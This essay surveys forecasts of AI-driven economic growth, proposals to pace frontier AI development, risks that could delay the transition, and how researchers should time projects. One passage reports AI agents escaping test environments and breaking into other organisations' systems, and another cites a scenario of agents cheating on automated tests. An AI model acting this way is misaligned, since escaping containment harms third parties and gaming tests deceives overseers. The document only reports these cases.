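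The requirement about spending is probably the hardest to meet. GDP growth is roughly the average growth of everything people buy, weighted by how much they spend on it. Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 20% a year and the output of everything else by 1%. If 80% of spending goes to automated goods, the economy grows by about 16%. But that share may fall as automated goods get cheaper. If it falls to 20%, the economy grows by less than 5%, even though the output of automated goods still grows by 20%.

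Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* cites Imas, who expects people to spend the money instead on things they value partly because a human made or did them. The essay itself suggests the money would go to "messy jobs", which aren't automated even when most of their tasks are. Land and other scarce physical resources could also take a growing share of spending.

Korinek and colleagues' model already allows for some of this. Its elasticity of 0.5 makes spending shift towards whatever AI can't do, and growth still reaches 15% for a time. The shift has to be large before it slows growth much, and AI starts from a small share of the economy. But the shift would slow growth more each year, which is another reason to expect a surge to fade.

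Demand could also be a problem, because in the extreme scenario almost all the extra income goes to owners of capital, and Korinek and colleagues' model leaves out recessions caused by falling spending. Owners could spend their gains on building more machines, and governments could tax and redistribute those gains. For now, firms are willing to invest. Slides accompanying *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) put investment in AI at $2.5 trillion over 2024–2027. With a required return of 15% a year and depreciation of 25%, that much capital would have to earn up to about $1 trillion a year, around ten times the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in July 2026. Wachter concludes that either a productivity boom is coming or this is the largest misallocation of capital in history. The spending shows that managers believe in the boom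 or fear losing to competitors who do, but it doesn't show that the boom will come.

Cyberattacks would have to destroy nearly a tenth of output in a single year to bring growth down from 15% to 5%. Growth would recover afterwards unless the damage was lasting.

### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill bet on whether growth will accelerate, and three other people joined them. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms. MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, defined as the highest level in any quarter a year or more earlier. Because the comparison is with the peak, a rebound from a recession doesn't count. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics later include AI systems in the population.

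MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so a bettor who cares only about the expected money breaks even if the chance of fast growth is 20%. Presumably, MacAskill's side thinks the chance is higher and Moll's side thinks it is lower. But $1 is worth less to someone in a booming economy, which is also why expected growth should raise interest rates. If money were worth half as much after a boom, the break-even chance would be 33%. The odds are therefore only a rough guide to what the five bettors believe.

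If MacAskill wins the bet, the economy will have grown at a rate most economists consider almost impossible, but the growth might not last and most people might not have gained from it. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, he would probably win by early 2030, with nearly one in eight workers unemployed.

A win for Moll would show even less. MacAskill would lose even if income per person grew by 14% every year from 2026 to 2033, reaching 2.5 times its starting level. He would also lose if the explosion began in 2034.

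A roughly 20% chance of at least one year of double-digit US growth by 2046 seems reasonable. This rough estimate falls between the results of two very different views, both combined with an assumed 75% chance that AI becomes capable enough to transform the economy by then. The economists' interval implies only about a 10% chance of growth above 7% even with rapid AI progress, which gives about 8% overall. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour, which gives about 38%. The comparison is loose because Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold is stricter than 10% growth but their deadline is much later.

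A smaller acceleration is much more likely. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that the economist Gad Levanon expects average growth of 3–4% through 2031 if there is no recession. Growth of 3.5% a year would double the economy in twenty years, while 2% would expand it by about half.

### What GDP misses

AI could improve people's lives a great deal while GDP grows slowly, because GDP mostly counts what people pay for. Someone who asks a free chatbot for tax advice instead of paying an accountant $300 gets the advice but lowers GDP by $300. For this reason, Korinek and colleagues leave out the value of AI that people use at home. Scientific results can also go uncounted, since a proof that anyone may read for free adds almost nothing to GDP.

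GDP can also grow quickly while most people gain little, as in the extreme scenario. It may become harder to interpret as the economy changes, and some of the Forecasting Research Institute's respondents doubted that it would still be a relevant measure after a radical transformation. They asked, for example, whether economic activity in space would count towards US GDP.

The gap between measured growth and actual benefits could be especially wide in medicine. If a $50 pill replaced a $100,000 course of cancer treatment, patients would live longer and spending on treatment would fall. Unless statisticians adjusted for how much better the pill was, its most direct effect would be to lower GDP.

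## What could delay or stop the transition?

Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Most other early forecasts rest on the same assumption, stated or not. The effect of a slowdown would depend on its length. Most of the group's methods gave dates between February and December 2027. A two-month delay would leave most of those dates in 2027, but a year's delay would move them all to 2028.

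Some slowing has already happened, mostly because things went wrong. According to *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. Over the summer, the company's agents had escaped their test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Pausing a training run slows research, but suspending a release may not slow it much if the company's staff can keep using the model.

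### How much time would pacing buy?

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), so the letter itself adds no delay. They turned to the government because a company that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes.

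In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in the hope of gaining "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law. One would require a company that had trained a much stronger model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next, and would let a government agency lengthen the wait. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day version.

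*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate what such waits would achieve. The first two columns of results are from Lifland, and the last is from Gould and Bostock.

| Wait before using a new model for research | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Superintelligence |
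|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60–90 days | 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The estimates agree, but they all come from the AI Futures Project's model. The estimates are small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If AI's contribution to research doubles every six months, a model that is two months older contributes about 21% less. If the doubling time shrinks to two months, the older model contributes half as much. A waiting period therefore has little effect at first and more as progress accelerates, which is what Amodei wants.

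Even so, the proposed wait would gain much less than a year or two. Lifland also generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. A law that took effect in late 2027 might be too late to affect the first milestone. In the same model, postponing one large training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

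Limiting the computing power that companies use for research would delay the transition more. Larsen and Dean (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies disclose how they use their chips, let an independent auditor check the figures, and spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

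A simple calculation supports this. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for this research before the cap, so a 15% cap would cut the research's computing power to about a quarter. In *AI Takeoff*, the blogger ronbodkin (2026) projects that AI computing power will grow 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the cap would keep the research's computing power about 17 months behind where it would otherwise be. AI itself should be delayed somewhat less, because algorithms would keep improving.

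Whether safety research delays the transition may depend on where its chips come from. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds, in an economic model, that if a company uses chips that would have served customers, AI reaches each level of capability on the same date as it would have otherwise. Taking the chips from capability research delays it. In one version of the model, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, and safety research on chips taken from customers cuts this to 51% without delay. The percentages depend heavily on Gan's assumptions, but the model suggests that higher spending on safety isn't necessarily a sign of a slowdown.

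A California bill introduced in December 2026 would impose a cap on research computing and a waiting period from April 2027, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The bill would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a much longer delay but does not forecast one. In its "Plan A" scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

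Under the agreement described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, both countries would ban rapid, automated AI research and publish what happens in their research data centres, so that each could check on the other and companies elsewhere could catch up. About 99% of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that governments could declare and inspect, and a secret project using smuggled chips would fall behind.

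The planners also had to prevent a sudden race if the deal collapsed. Chips would pile up during the slowdown, so a new race might start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Under Plan A, each side could therefore destroy the other's new data centres, either with remote kill switches or because the centres were in third countries. Without an arrangement like this, much of the time gained could be lost within months if the deal broke down.

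Plan A would delay superintelligence by ten years, but the AI transition by much less. In the scenario, AI matches top experts at nearly everything by the mid-2030s. GDP is growing by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Even if a treaty delayed superintelligence, then, researchers couldn't count on today's tools and jobs lasting another decade.

The planners put the chance of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. The openness it would require is a large obstacle. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, a METR employee calls complete research transparency "a very tall order", because companies would have to give up extremely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China.

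One commenter on *AI 2040* would go further and tightly limit the supply of computing power, which they think could often delay the transition by 15 to 30 years on its own. Another objects that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to run on modest hardware, which rules about data centres would not cover. Kokotajlo's group also allows for an indefinite pause if nobody learns how to make superintelligence safe.

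### Who opposes a slowdown?

Many people in Washington worry that China would overtake the United States if the US slowed its AI development. Parrack replies that the US leads by only a few months in research but has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. A leading US company has perhaps 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast. It could then slow to roughly half speed without losing ground. The argument is weaker if China pools its companies' chips or if export controls fail. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that Chinese companies learn from American models, so they would slow down too if US companies did.

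This makes a domestic slowdown of some months, or perhaps a year, look feasible. It doesn't show that the United States could slow down alone for a decade, and Lifland thinks only a slowdown of many years would make the risks very small.

Others object to an AI company proposing the rules. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned in October that a safety bill written by Anthropic would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wants regulation but doesn't trust the industry to write it, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei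 quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short and wants development to stop.

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, expects governments to try some form of pacing soon but complains that nobody has settled what it would mean. Both points seem about right. Further delays of weeks or months are likely, if only because accidents will force them. A one-year delay would require a strict law or an agreement among the leading companies. A ten-year delay would also require China's cooperation, and even Plan A's designers think it will probably not happen.

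### Chips and electricity

AI companies need a fast-growing supply of chips, and few factories can make the best ones. A shortage would slow progress but not stop it, because the chips already running would keep working. If computing power is due to grow 2.8-fold in a year and half the new chips fail to arrive, it grows 1.9-fold and ends the year four and a half months behind schedule.

Export controls have less effect on when someone first builds very capable AI, because they mainly restrict China and the leading companies are American. They could delay the transition longer in China. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they could also make a US slowdown easier by protecting the US lead, and Amodei backs three bills to tighten them.

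A shortage of electricity could also delay the transition. Companies can build a data centre in a year or two, but a new transmission line or nuclear plant often takes much longer. They can avoid some of this delay by generating their own power or building where electricity is plentiful. If every new data centre opened a year late, computing power would be a year behind and AI progress somewhat less.

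So far, companies are planning as if they will get both. The largest cloud companies intend to spend $500 billion more on equipment and buildings than they did in 2026, according to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026). Plans of that size suggest that shortages are more likely to cause delays of months than of many years, though they don't prove that the power will be available.

### A fall in AI investment

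Those plans depend on investors continuing to pay for them. In the December 2026 FT-Booth survey, macroeconomists expected the US economy to keep growing and saw little risk of a recession soon. They most often predicted that the next one would start in 2029 or later, and they thought its most likely cause would be a collapse in AI-related spending.

Econbrowser explains that such a collapse could spread because technology companies make up between a third and a half of the value of the S&P 500 index, so a fall in AI spending and a stock market crash could each make the other worse. Another concern is "circular financing", in which suppliers help to fund their own customers. Nvidia alone accounts for about $700 billion of corporate commitments. If one large buyer ran out of money, its suppliers could lose both their sales and their investments.

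If a crash cut the growth of computing power from 2.8-fold to 1.5-fold a year for three years, computing power would end up about 22 months behind schedule. Revenue from customers would lessen the effect, and companies with less money for chips would have more reason to look for efficient algorithms. A delay to the transition of one to three years seems plausible.

The timing of a crash matters as much as its size. A crash in 2029 could delay an AI system due in 2031, but not one that arrived in 2027. It could also slow the adoption of AI that already existed, since firms short of money put off reorganising. The risk of a crash therefore has little effect on the earliest forecast dates but pushes back the later ones.

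### War over Taiwan

One company, TSMC, makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. A war or blockade there could suddenly cut off the supply, and factories elsewhere could quickly replace only part of it. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and took more than four years to begin large-scale production there, even in peacetime and with its Taiwanese engineers available to help.

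Three years without new advanced chips would set computing power back at least three years. Companies would still have their existing chips, and AI could still speed up the search for better algorithms. Progress might slow only moderately if AI can largely replace experiments with thinking, but otherwise progress might nearly stop until the chip factories reopened.

Nobody has a good way to estimate the chance of such a war, and that chance depends partly on AI. Kokotajlo worries that a country about to fall behind permanently might attack while it still could. In that case the risk would be highest when AI was advancing fastest. But a war might lead governments to spend heavily on military AI, so it wouldn't necessarily slow every kind of research.

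### A technical plateau

AI could also stop improving because current methods reach their limits. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) describes a scenario in which companies use up the good training data and AI agents learn to cheat on automated tests instead of mastering the tasks, so progress levels off by late 2026. But METR estimated in November that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and AI has solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

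A partial plateau is more plausible. Ronbodkin's model, which builds on the AI Futures Project's, separates two kinds of research judgement. The first is whether an idea that works in a small experiment will also work in a large training run, which a company can check by doing the large run. The second is whether a better test score means a more useful model, which is much harder to check. In the model, Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives in June 2027 if AI improves at both equally fast, and in February 2029 if it improves at the second only one sixth as fast.

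In that case, a severe weakness delays the transition by 20 months. An indefinite delay would need a barrier that neither more computing power nor AI-assisted research could overcome. Kokotajlo observes that whenever sceptics have named a barrier, researchers have got past it within a couple of years. This record gives early forecasts some support, though it can't rule out a barrier that nobody has reached yet. Even if AI stayed at today's level, Kokotajlo thinks it could change society over twenty years about as much as the internet did.

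### Why the risks can't simply be added up

In Özcan and colleagues' plateau scenario, a trade war makes data centres more expensive and disappointing models put investors off, so companies can't afford the larger training runs that might have restored confidence. A war over Taiwan would cause a chip shortage and probably a stock market crash.

Suppose five risks each have a 10% chance of causing a two-year delay. The chance of at least one delay is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) if the risks are independent, and 10% if they always occur together. Adding the probabilities would overstate it at 50%. The lengths of the delays can't simply be added either, because a two-year shortage of chips and a two-year shortage of money cause a delay of about two years, not four, if they happen at the same time. Linked risks can make any delay less likely but a very bad run of events more likely, since each failure makes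 it harder to recover from the others.

Some of the risks also make others less likely. If AI stopped improving, there would be little pressure for a treaty to slow it down. If investment collapsed, the remaining data centres would have less trouble getting electricity.

### What a possible delay does to a forecast

Suppose a forecaster is sure that a milestone will arrive between the start of 2027 and the end of 2030, with every month equally likely. Adding a 25% chance of a ten-year delay, whatever the original date, leaves a 75% chance that the milestone arrives in 2027–2030 and a 25% chance that it arrives in 2037–2040.

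| Chance of arrival by the end of | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2036 | 2038 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay possible | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% chance of a ten-year delay | 19% | 38% | 56% | 75% | 75% | 88% | 100% |

The median moves by only eight months, from the end of 2028 to August 2029, but the date by which the forecaster is 90% sure moves by almost nine years, from August 2030 to May 2039. A research project that seemed certain to be overtaken by 2031 now has a one-in-four chance of still being needed at the end of 2036.

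## Which research should start now, and which should wait?

When tools improve quickly, a project that starts later can finish first. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), a half-joking paper from an astronomy department, worked out when this happens. They assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months, and that whoever buys a computer has to finish the job on it. A job that would take 40 months on today's machine then finishes just as early if the researchers spend 25 months at the beach, buy a new computer and run it for 15. The finishing time is

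finish = s + N × 2^(−s/D)

where N is how long the job would take at today's speed, s is how long the researchers wait and D is the doubling time. Each extra month of waiting adds a month to the first term but takes less and less off the second. The earliest finish comes from waiting until the job would take D ÷ ln 2, or about 1.44 doubling times. For computers in 1999, that was 26 months. Any shorter job should start at once.

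Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, applied the same reasoning to spaceships and called it the "wait calculation". At 150 kilometres per second, a trip to Barnard's Star, six light years away, would take 12,000 years, and faster ships launched later would overtake the travellers. In Kennedy's example, quoted by Centauri Dreams, speeds double every century, so a crew that waits 690 years can make the trip in 100 and arrive after 790. The best plan, quoted in Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020), is to leave slightly earlier, after about 635 years, and arrive after about 780. The 145-year journey is again about 1.44 doubling times. Ships that leave after that date arrive later, so Kennedy considered it irrational to keep waiting.

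AI companies face the same problem when they train a model. According to Epoch AI, better algorithms and chips together make training about four times as efficient each year. A training run longer than about nine months would therefore produce a worse model than a shorter run that started later.

The calculation assumes that progress continues while people wait. *Simulations* (2012) warns that Moore's law, the trend behind Gottbrath and colleagues' 18 months, is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. A commenter on Centauri Dreams adds that if everyone had waited for faster computers, nobody would have bought the slow ones, whose sales paid for the development of faster ones. A biologist who waits for better AI is less likely to hold up its progress, because AI companies will keep improving it anyway. But if all biologists wait, nobody will improve the laboratory methods.

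### Can the project change its tools?

Suppose that a project would take eight years at today's research speed, and that this speed doubles every two years. A team that must fix its methods at the start is in the same position as Kennedy's travellers, while one that can adopt better tools as they appear speeds up as it works. The table gives the year the project finishes, with the years of work in brackets.

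| Start | Methods fixed at the start | Better tools adopted along the way |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 8.0 (8.0) | 3.8 (3.8) |
| After 1 year | 6.7 (5.7) | 4.1 (3.1) |
| After 2 years | 6.0 (4.0) | 4.5 (2.5) |
| After 3 years | 5.8 (2.8) | 5.0 (2.0) |
| After 5 years | 6.4 (1.4) | 6.2 (1.2) |

If a project's methods are fixed, waiting three years to start it reduces the work and brings the finish forward by more than two years. If the methods can adapt, the same wait halves the work but delays the finish by about 14 months.

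A reader of One Useful Thing's *The Lazy Tyranny of the Wait Calculation* made much the same point. People can switch to a new AI model partway through a project and keep their data, tests and understanding of the problem, whereas star travellers can't use an engine invented after they leave.

Most real projects fall somewhere in between. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, models how firms adopt AI, and includes the fraction of later improvement that a system already in use can capture. If we add this fraction to the eight-year example, waiting brings an earlier finish only when the project, started now, would last longer than

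(D ÷ ln 2) ÷ (1 − fraction captured)

With a two-year doubling time, this limit is 2.9 years for a project that captures none of the improvement, 5.8 years for one that captures half and 11.5 years for one that captures three quarters. The example would take 4.6 years if it captured half, so it should start now. If it captured only a quarter, it would finish soonest by waiting 17 months, but only seven weeks earlier than if it started now.

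A team that can change AI models halfway through a project can sensibly take on a longer one than some common advice allows. In the talk *Advice for a (young) investigator* (2025), Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic, recommends projects shorter than the timescale on which AI improves, and thinks it is better to wait and use a newer model for anything longer. That is right for a training run. For a groundbreaking project, *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) suggests that it may be worth starting now in the hope that better agents will help to finish it.

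The best wait also depends on the doubling time, and two years may be too optimistic for many fields. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) describes a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech in which researchers reported that AI saved them about seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would make them only about 1.2 times as fast. If research speed doubled every five years, the best wait for the eight-year project with fixed methods would shrink to nine months and bring the finish forward by about two weeks. If speed instead grew at the two-year doubling rate but progress stopped after a year, a team that waited three years would finish in year 8.7, later than if it had started at once.

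### Steps that take a fixed time

Now suppose the project also needs a cohort study, which follows a group of people for five years to see who falls ill. AI can't shorten those five years. If the team starts everything now and adopts better tools as it goes, the other work takes 3.8 years and can happen alongside the study, so the project finishes in year 5. If the team waits three years, the project finishes in year 8, because each year of waiting delays the end of the study by a year.

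The team can do better still by splitting the project. If it recruits the participants now and leaves the other work until year 3, both parts finish in year 5, and the other work takes half the effort. This assumes that most of that work doesn't depend on the final data. If all of it does, a project that starts now finishes in year 6.2 and one that starts in year 3 finishes in year 8.5, so waiting still delays the finish by more than two years.

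The researchers who start the study have to decide what to collect before they know what future AI could do with it. Later tools can't recover a blood sample that nobody took, so where storage is cheap, it makes sense to collect more than today's methods can use.

The same reasoning applies to other research with slow physical steps, such as running long field experiments or building a large instrument. These steps will probably limit more projects as the rest of the work gets faster. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that AI has so far helped researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere. Nearly half of the researchers in Gamble's account said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing.

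Some research has to start early because each stage depends on the one before. Ord calls this "serial depth" in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), but is unsure how much of a head start it justifies. The business examples Ord knew of suggested a couple of years at most.

### What is lost by waiting?

Projects that are mostly programming are the most tempting to delay, because AI has improved so quickly at it. If the engineering time a project needs halves every year, software that would take 12 months to build now would take three months in two years. A team that waits two years would get its software in month 27 instead of month 12, but would have nine more months to spend on other work.

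Because AI may soon make some research easier, a group with more ideas than time has good reason to leave some ideas as written plans and first do the work that loses value if it comes late. For example, a security researcher should find a flaw before attackers do, and a study of how today's AI systems behave is most useful while legislators are still deciding how to regulate them. Research that removes an obstacle for many other teams is also worth doing early, even if AI would soon make it easier. Waiting may also save less time than it seems to, as *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* points out that checking and publishing results can take a lot of time even when AI writes the code.

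People who wait also miss the chance to learn. One Useful Thing describes how its author spent years building games that teach business skills and help teams come up with ideas. GPT-4 could later do much of the same work from a written prompt, so in one sense "we could have waited". But the author could write good prompts only because of the experience gained from building the games. A project meant mainly for learning should be smaller and more experimental than one meant to deliver a finished product.

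In Tewari's model, a pilot can provide some of this learning at limited cost. Suppose a laboratory could build an automated research system for £2 million. With today's AI, the system would do useful work worth £1 million in the first period. In the second period, AI is equally likely to be no better or five times as good.

- If the laboratory builds now and can capture a quarter of any improvement, the system does £1 million of work in the first period and £1.5 million on average in the second. After the building cost, the laboratory gains £0.5 million.
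- If it waits and builds only if AI improves, it has a 50% chance of gaining £3 million, worth £1.5 million on average.
- If it spends £0.3 million on a pilot that makes it 20% better at using AI, it has a 50% chance of gaining £4 million. After the cost of the pilot, that is worth £1.7 million on average.

Building now would be better than running the pilot only if the system could capture more than 85% of the improvement. If the laboratory learned nothing from the pilot, running it would be worse than waiting. The numbers are invented, and Tewari's model leaves out competitors, who might finish first.

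However, better tools in the future don't always justify waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models when a company should pause AI development to do safety research. In one scenario, the best time is when the company reaches the Automated Coder milestone, even if safety research becomes three times as productive during the takeoff that follows. The best date moves later only if early findings also lose much of their value as AI changes. The model includes a risk of catastrophe during development, so delay is more harmful than in most fields. But researchers in any field would benefit from asking whether today's findings will still be true of the world, or of AI, in five years.

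Ord's 2014 essay makes a stronger case for leaving specialised research until later. Researchers who start decades ahead may choose the wrong problem or lack tools that would have made the work easy. Ord thought specific research on existential risks might be worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as later, while training people and working out which direction to take were worth more early on, because all later work would benefit. But Ord was relying on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038, which leaves much less time to wait for a clearer view.

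### If the AI transition comes first

So far, finishing a research project late has only delayed its benefits, but if AI transforms the world first, the results may come too late to matter. Ord, writing for Forethought, gives the example of a book, which takes about five years from the first plan to any real influence on readers. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within that time at one in five. Even if a late book is worth nothing, the project keeps 80% of the expected value it would have without that risk.

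Earlier forecasts make the loss larger. The table repeats the calculation for projects that began in early 2026, using Ord's and Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasts from that time (≈ marks an estimate).

| When the result takes effect | Value left, on Ord's forecast | Value left, on Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2029 | 90% | 72% |
| Early 2031 | 80% | About 50% |
| Early 2033 | ≈69% | 37% |
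| Early 2037 | ≈53% | 24% |
| End of 2046 | ≈37% | ≈13% |

Even a project due to take effect at the start of 2028 would keep only 35–65% of its value under Lifland and colleagues' November forecast for Top-Expert-Dominating AI.

But that assumes a result becomes worthless as soon as AI reaches the milestone, which is often wrong. A better way to treat patients would still be useful while hospitals worked much as they do now, even if a company already had superhuman AI. If p is the chance that the milestone comes first and f is the share of its value that a late result keeps, the project is worth

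(1 − p) + p × f

of its original value. With p = 50% and f = 50%, that is 75%. For some projects, f could be more than 1. A long record of people's health might be worth more after the transition, when AI could learn much more from it.

Even a large discount for late results doesn't rule out a slow project, because faster projects are discounted too. On Ord's forecast, a project that takes effect in early 2037 has to be worth 1.7 times as much, before discounting, as one that takes effect in early 2029 to be an equally good choice. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it has to be worth three times as much. Ord points out that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it would still be their best after discounting about half the time. On Kokotajlo's forecast, it would remain the best less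 often.

Ord nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, a book about existential risks, because AGI seemed too close. There turned out to be enough time, and Ord often meets people who work on those risks because they read the book. One success is weak evidence of how often such projects succeed, but it shows what someone gives up by planning only for the earliest dates.

### Will AI solve the problem anyway?

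A broader argument for waiting is that if AI will soon do research much better than people can, it makes little sense to spend ten years on a problem that AI could solve in a month. *Academia x Industry* (2026), on research into computer chips, advises researchers to work out which tools and discoveries will arrive anyway, so that they can concentrate on harder long-term problems. Sohl-Dickstein warns against projects that larger models will solve before the researcher has finished, and argues that even someone who publishes first has wasted their time if others were about to do the same thing.

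AI settled hundreds of open mathematical problems in the autumn of 2026, so mathematicians have good reason to seriously consider waiting. Someone who only wants to know whether a famous conjecture is true could reasonably leave it to AI.

In fields where results take longer to reach people, the value of present work depends on how much sooner it helps them than AI would. Suppose a new malaria treatment would save 20,000 lives a year, and researchers could have it in use by 2034. Their work would save 120,000 lives if AI would otherwise provide an equally good treatment in 2040, but 40,000 if AI would provide it in 2036. The longer AI's treatment would take to pass trials and come into use, the more the present work is worth.

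Many problems also persist for reasons other than a lack of ideas. Effective HIV drugs exist, but people still go without them when governments cut the programmes that supply them. Ending factory farming is harder still, because it would take new factories, new laws and a change in what people want to eat. The meat industry can also use AI to make its farms more profitable or to resist new rules, whereas efforts to end malaria face no comparable industry opposition.

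Some of these obstacles could be smaller than they look. AI might design a much cheaper way to produce cultured meat, and investors made rich by AI could pay for many factories at once. Production might then expand in a few years. It is less clear that people would eat the meat, although a large enough price difference could change their habits quickly.

If a whole field stops work to wait for AI, it loses the people who would know how to use AI when it comes. Their knowledge may be needed to choose the right question or notice a wrong answer. And if the prospect of better AI made present research pointless, much of today's AI research would be pointless too, including work on making AI safe.

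These replies show that present work isn't useless, but researchers also need to know whether they could do something better. Suppose AI cuts a project's expected value from ten units to three. A researcher who could switch to a project worth four should do so. This is the best version of the argument for changing direction, but it has to be made project by project because AI makes some work more valuable. For example, if AI gives many more people the knowledge to build a biological weapon, controlling the materials becomes more important.

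Researchers should also avoid counting the same loss twice. If they have already halved their estimate of a project's value because AI may arrive first, that reduction includes the chance that AI then solves the problem.

### Sorting projects

Four questions are enough to sort most projects, as long as the researcher answers them separately for each part of the project.

1. **If AI matched the best researchers in 2030, when would people get the same result without this project?** The answer should include the time for tests, production and approval. If that date is hardly later than the project's own, the researcher should look for something else to do. Many attempts to prove well-known conjectures now fall into this group.
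2. **Which steps take a fixed time?** If the result is still worth having, these should start now. A team studying how soils recover from drought should set up its plots this year, even if it has no idea which AI will analyse the measurements.
3. **Can the rest of the project adopt better tools as it goes?** If it can, an early start gives the earliest finish. If it can't, the team should first try to make it more flexible, for example by keeping its data separate from any particular AI model. It should delay only if the work would still take longer than about 1.44 doubling times.
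4. **How much would be lost if the result came a year later?** If the answer is very little, the team can postpone the programming and run a small pilot in the meantime. If people would die or a decision would go ahead without the evidence, it should start now and accept the extra work.

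## How should a ten- or twenty-year research programme be planned?

A research programme is a group of projects that share money, people and equipment. Its planners can back work that suits several futures and move money between projects as they learn more. They need that flexibility because the forecasts differ so widely. The expert panel's forecast gives about a 15% chance that very capable AI will exist by the end of 2036, halfway through a twenty-year programme that starts in 2027. Ord's forecast gives about 46%, and Kokotajlo's from early 2026 gives about 76%, though each uses a different milestone.

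Ord, writing for Forethought, warns against two common responses to uncertainty about when AI will transform society. One is to pick whichever date is most convenient, because no expert can rule it out. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The other is to wait until the date is clear, but it will probably stay unclear until the transition is under way, when only hasty and blunt responses will be possible.

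### Hedging

A funder hedges by putting some money into projects that would do well if its main expectation turned out to be wrong. Suppose it has £100 million for two kinds of project. The short ones are useful only if the transition comes by the end of 2036, and the long ones only if it comes later. If each doubling of spending on either kind adds the same amount of value, the best split gives each kind a share equal to the probability that it will be useful. The funder should then spend £46 million on short projects if it uses Ord's forecast, or £15 million if it uses the expert panel's.

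Hedging makes sense here because the first few million pounds spent in an area usually achieve more than the last few. If every pound achieved the same amount, putting everything into long projects would have the highest expected value under either forecast, but under Ord's it would also have a 46% chance of achieving nothing. Few real projects are useless in one of the two futures, though, so planners can often give up less to hedge by choosing work that helps in both.

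### Staged funding

With staged funding, the funder commits money in steps and decides at each step whether to continue, change or stop the programme. Suppose a ten-year programme costs £100 million, and the funder holds back £60 million until a review in year four. If there is a 30% chance that AI will have made the remaining work unnecessary by then, the review frees £18 million on average for something else. A review that costs £3 million is worth holding if that chance is above 5%.

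The review has drawbacks beyond the expense of carrying it out. Good researchers may leave for more secure jobs, suppliers may charge more for short contracts, and a nervous committee may cancel work that would have succeeded.

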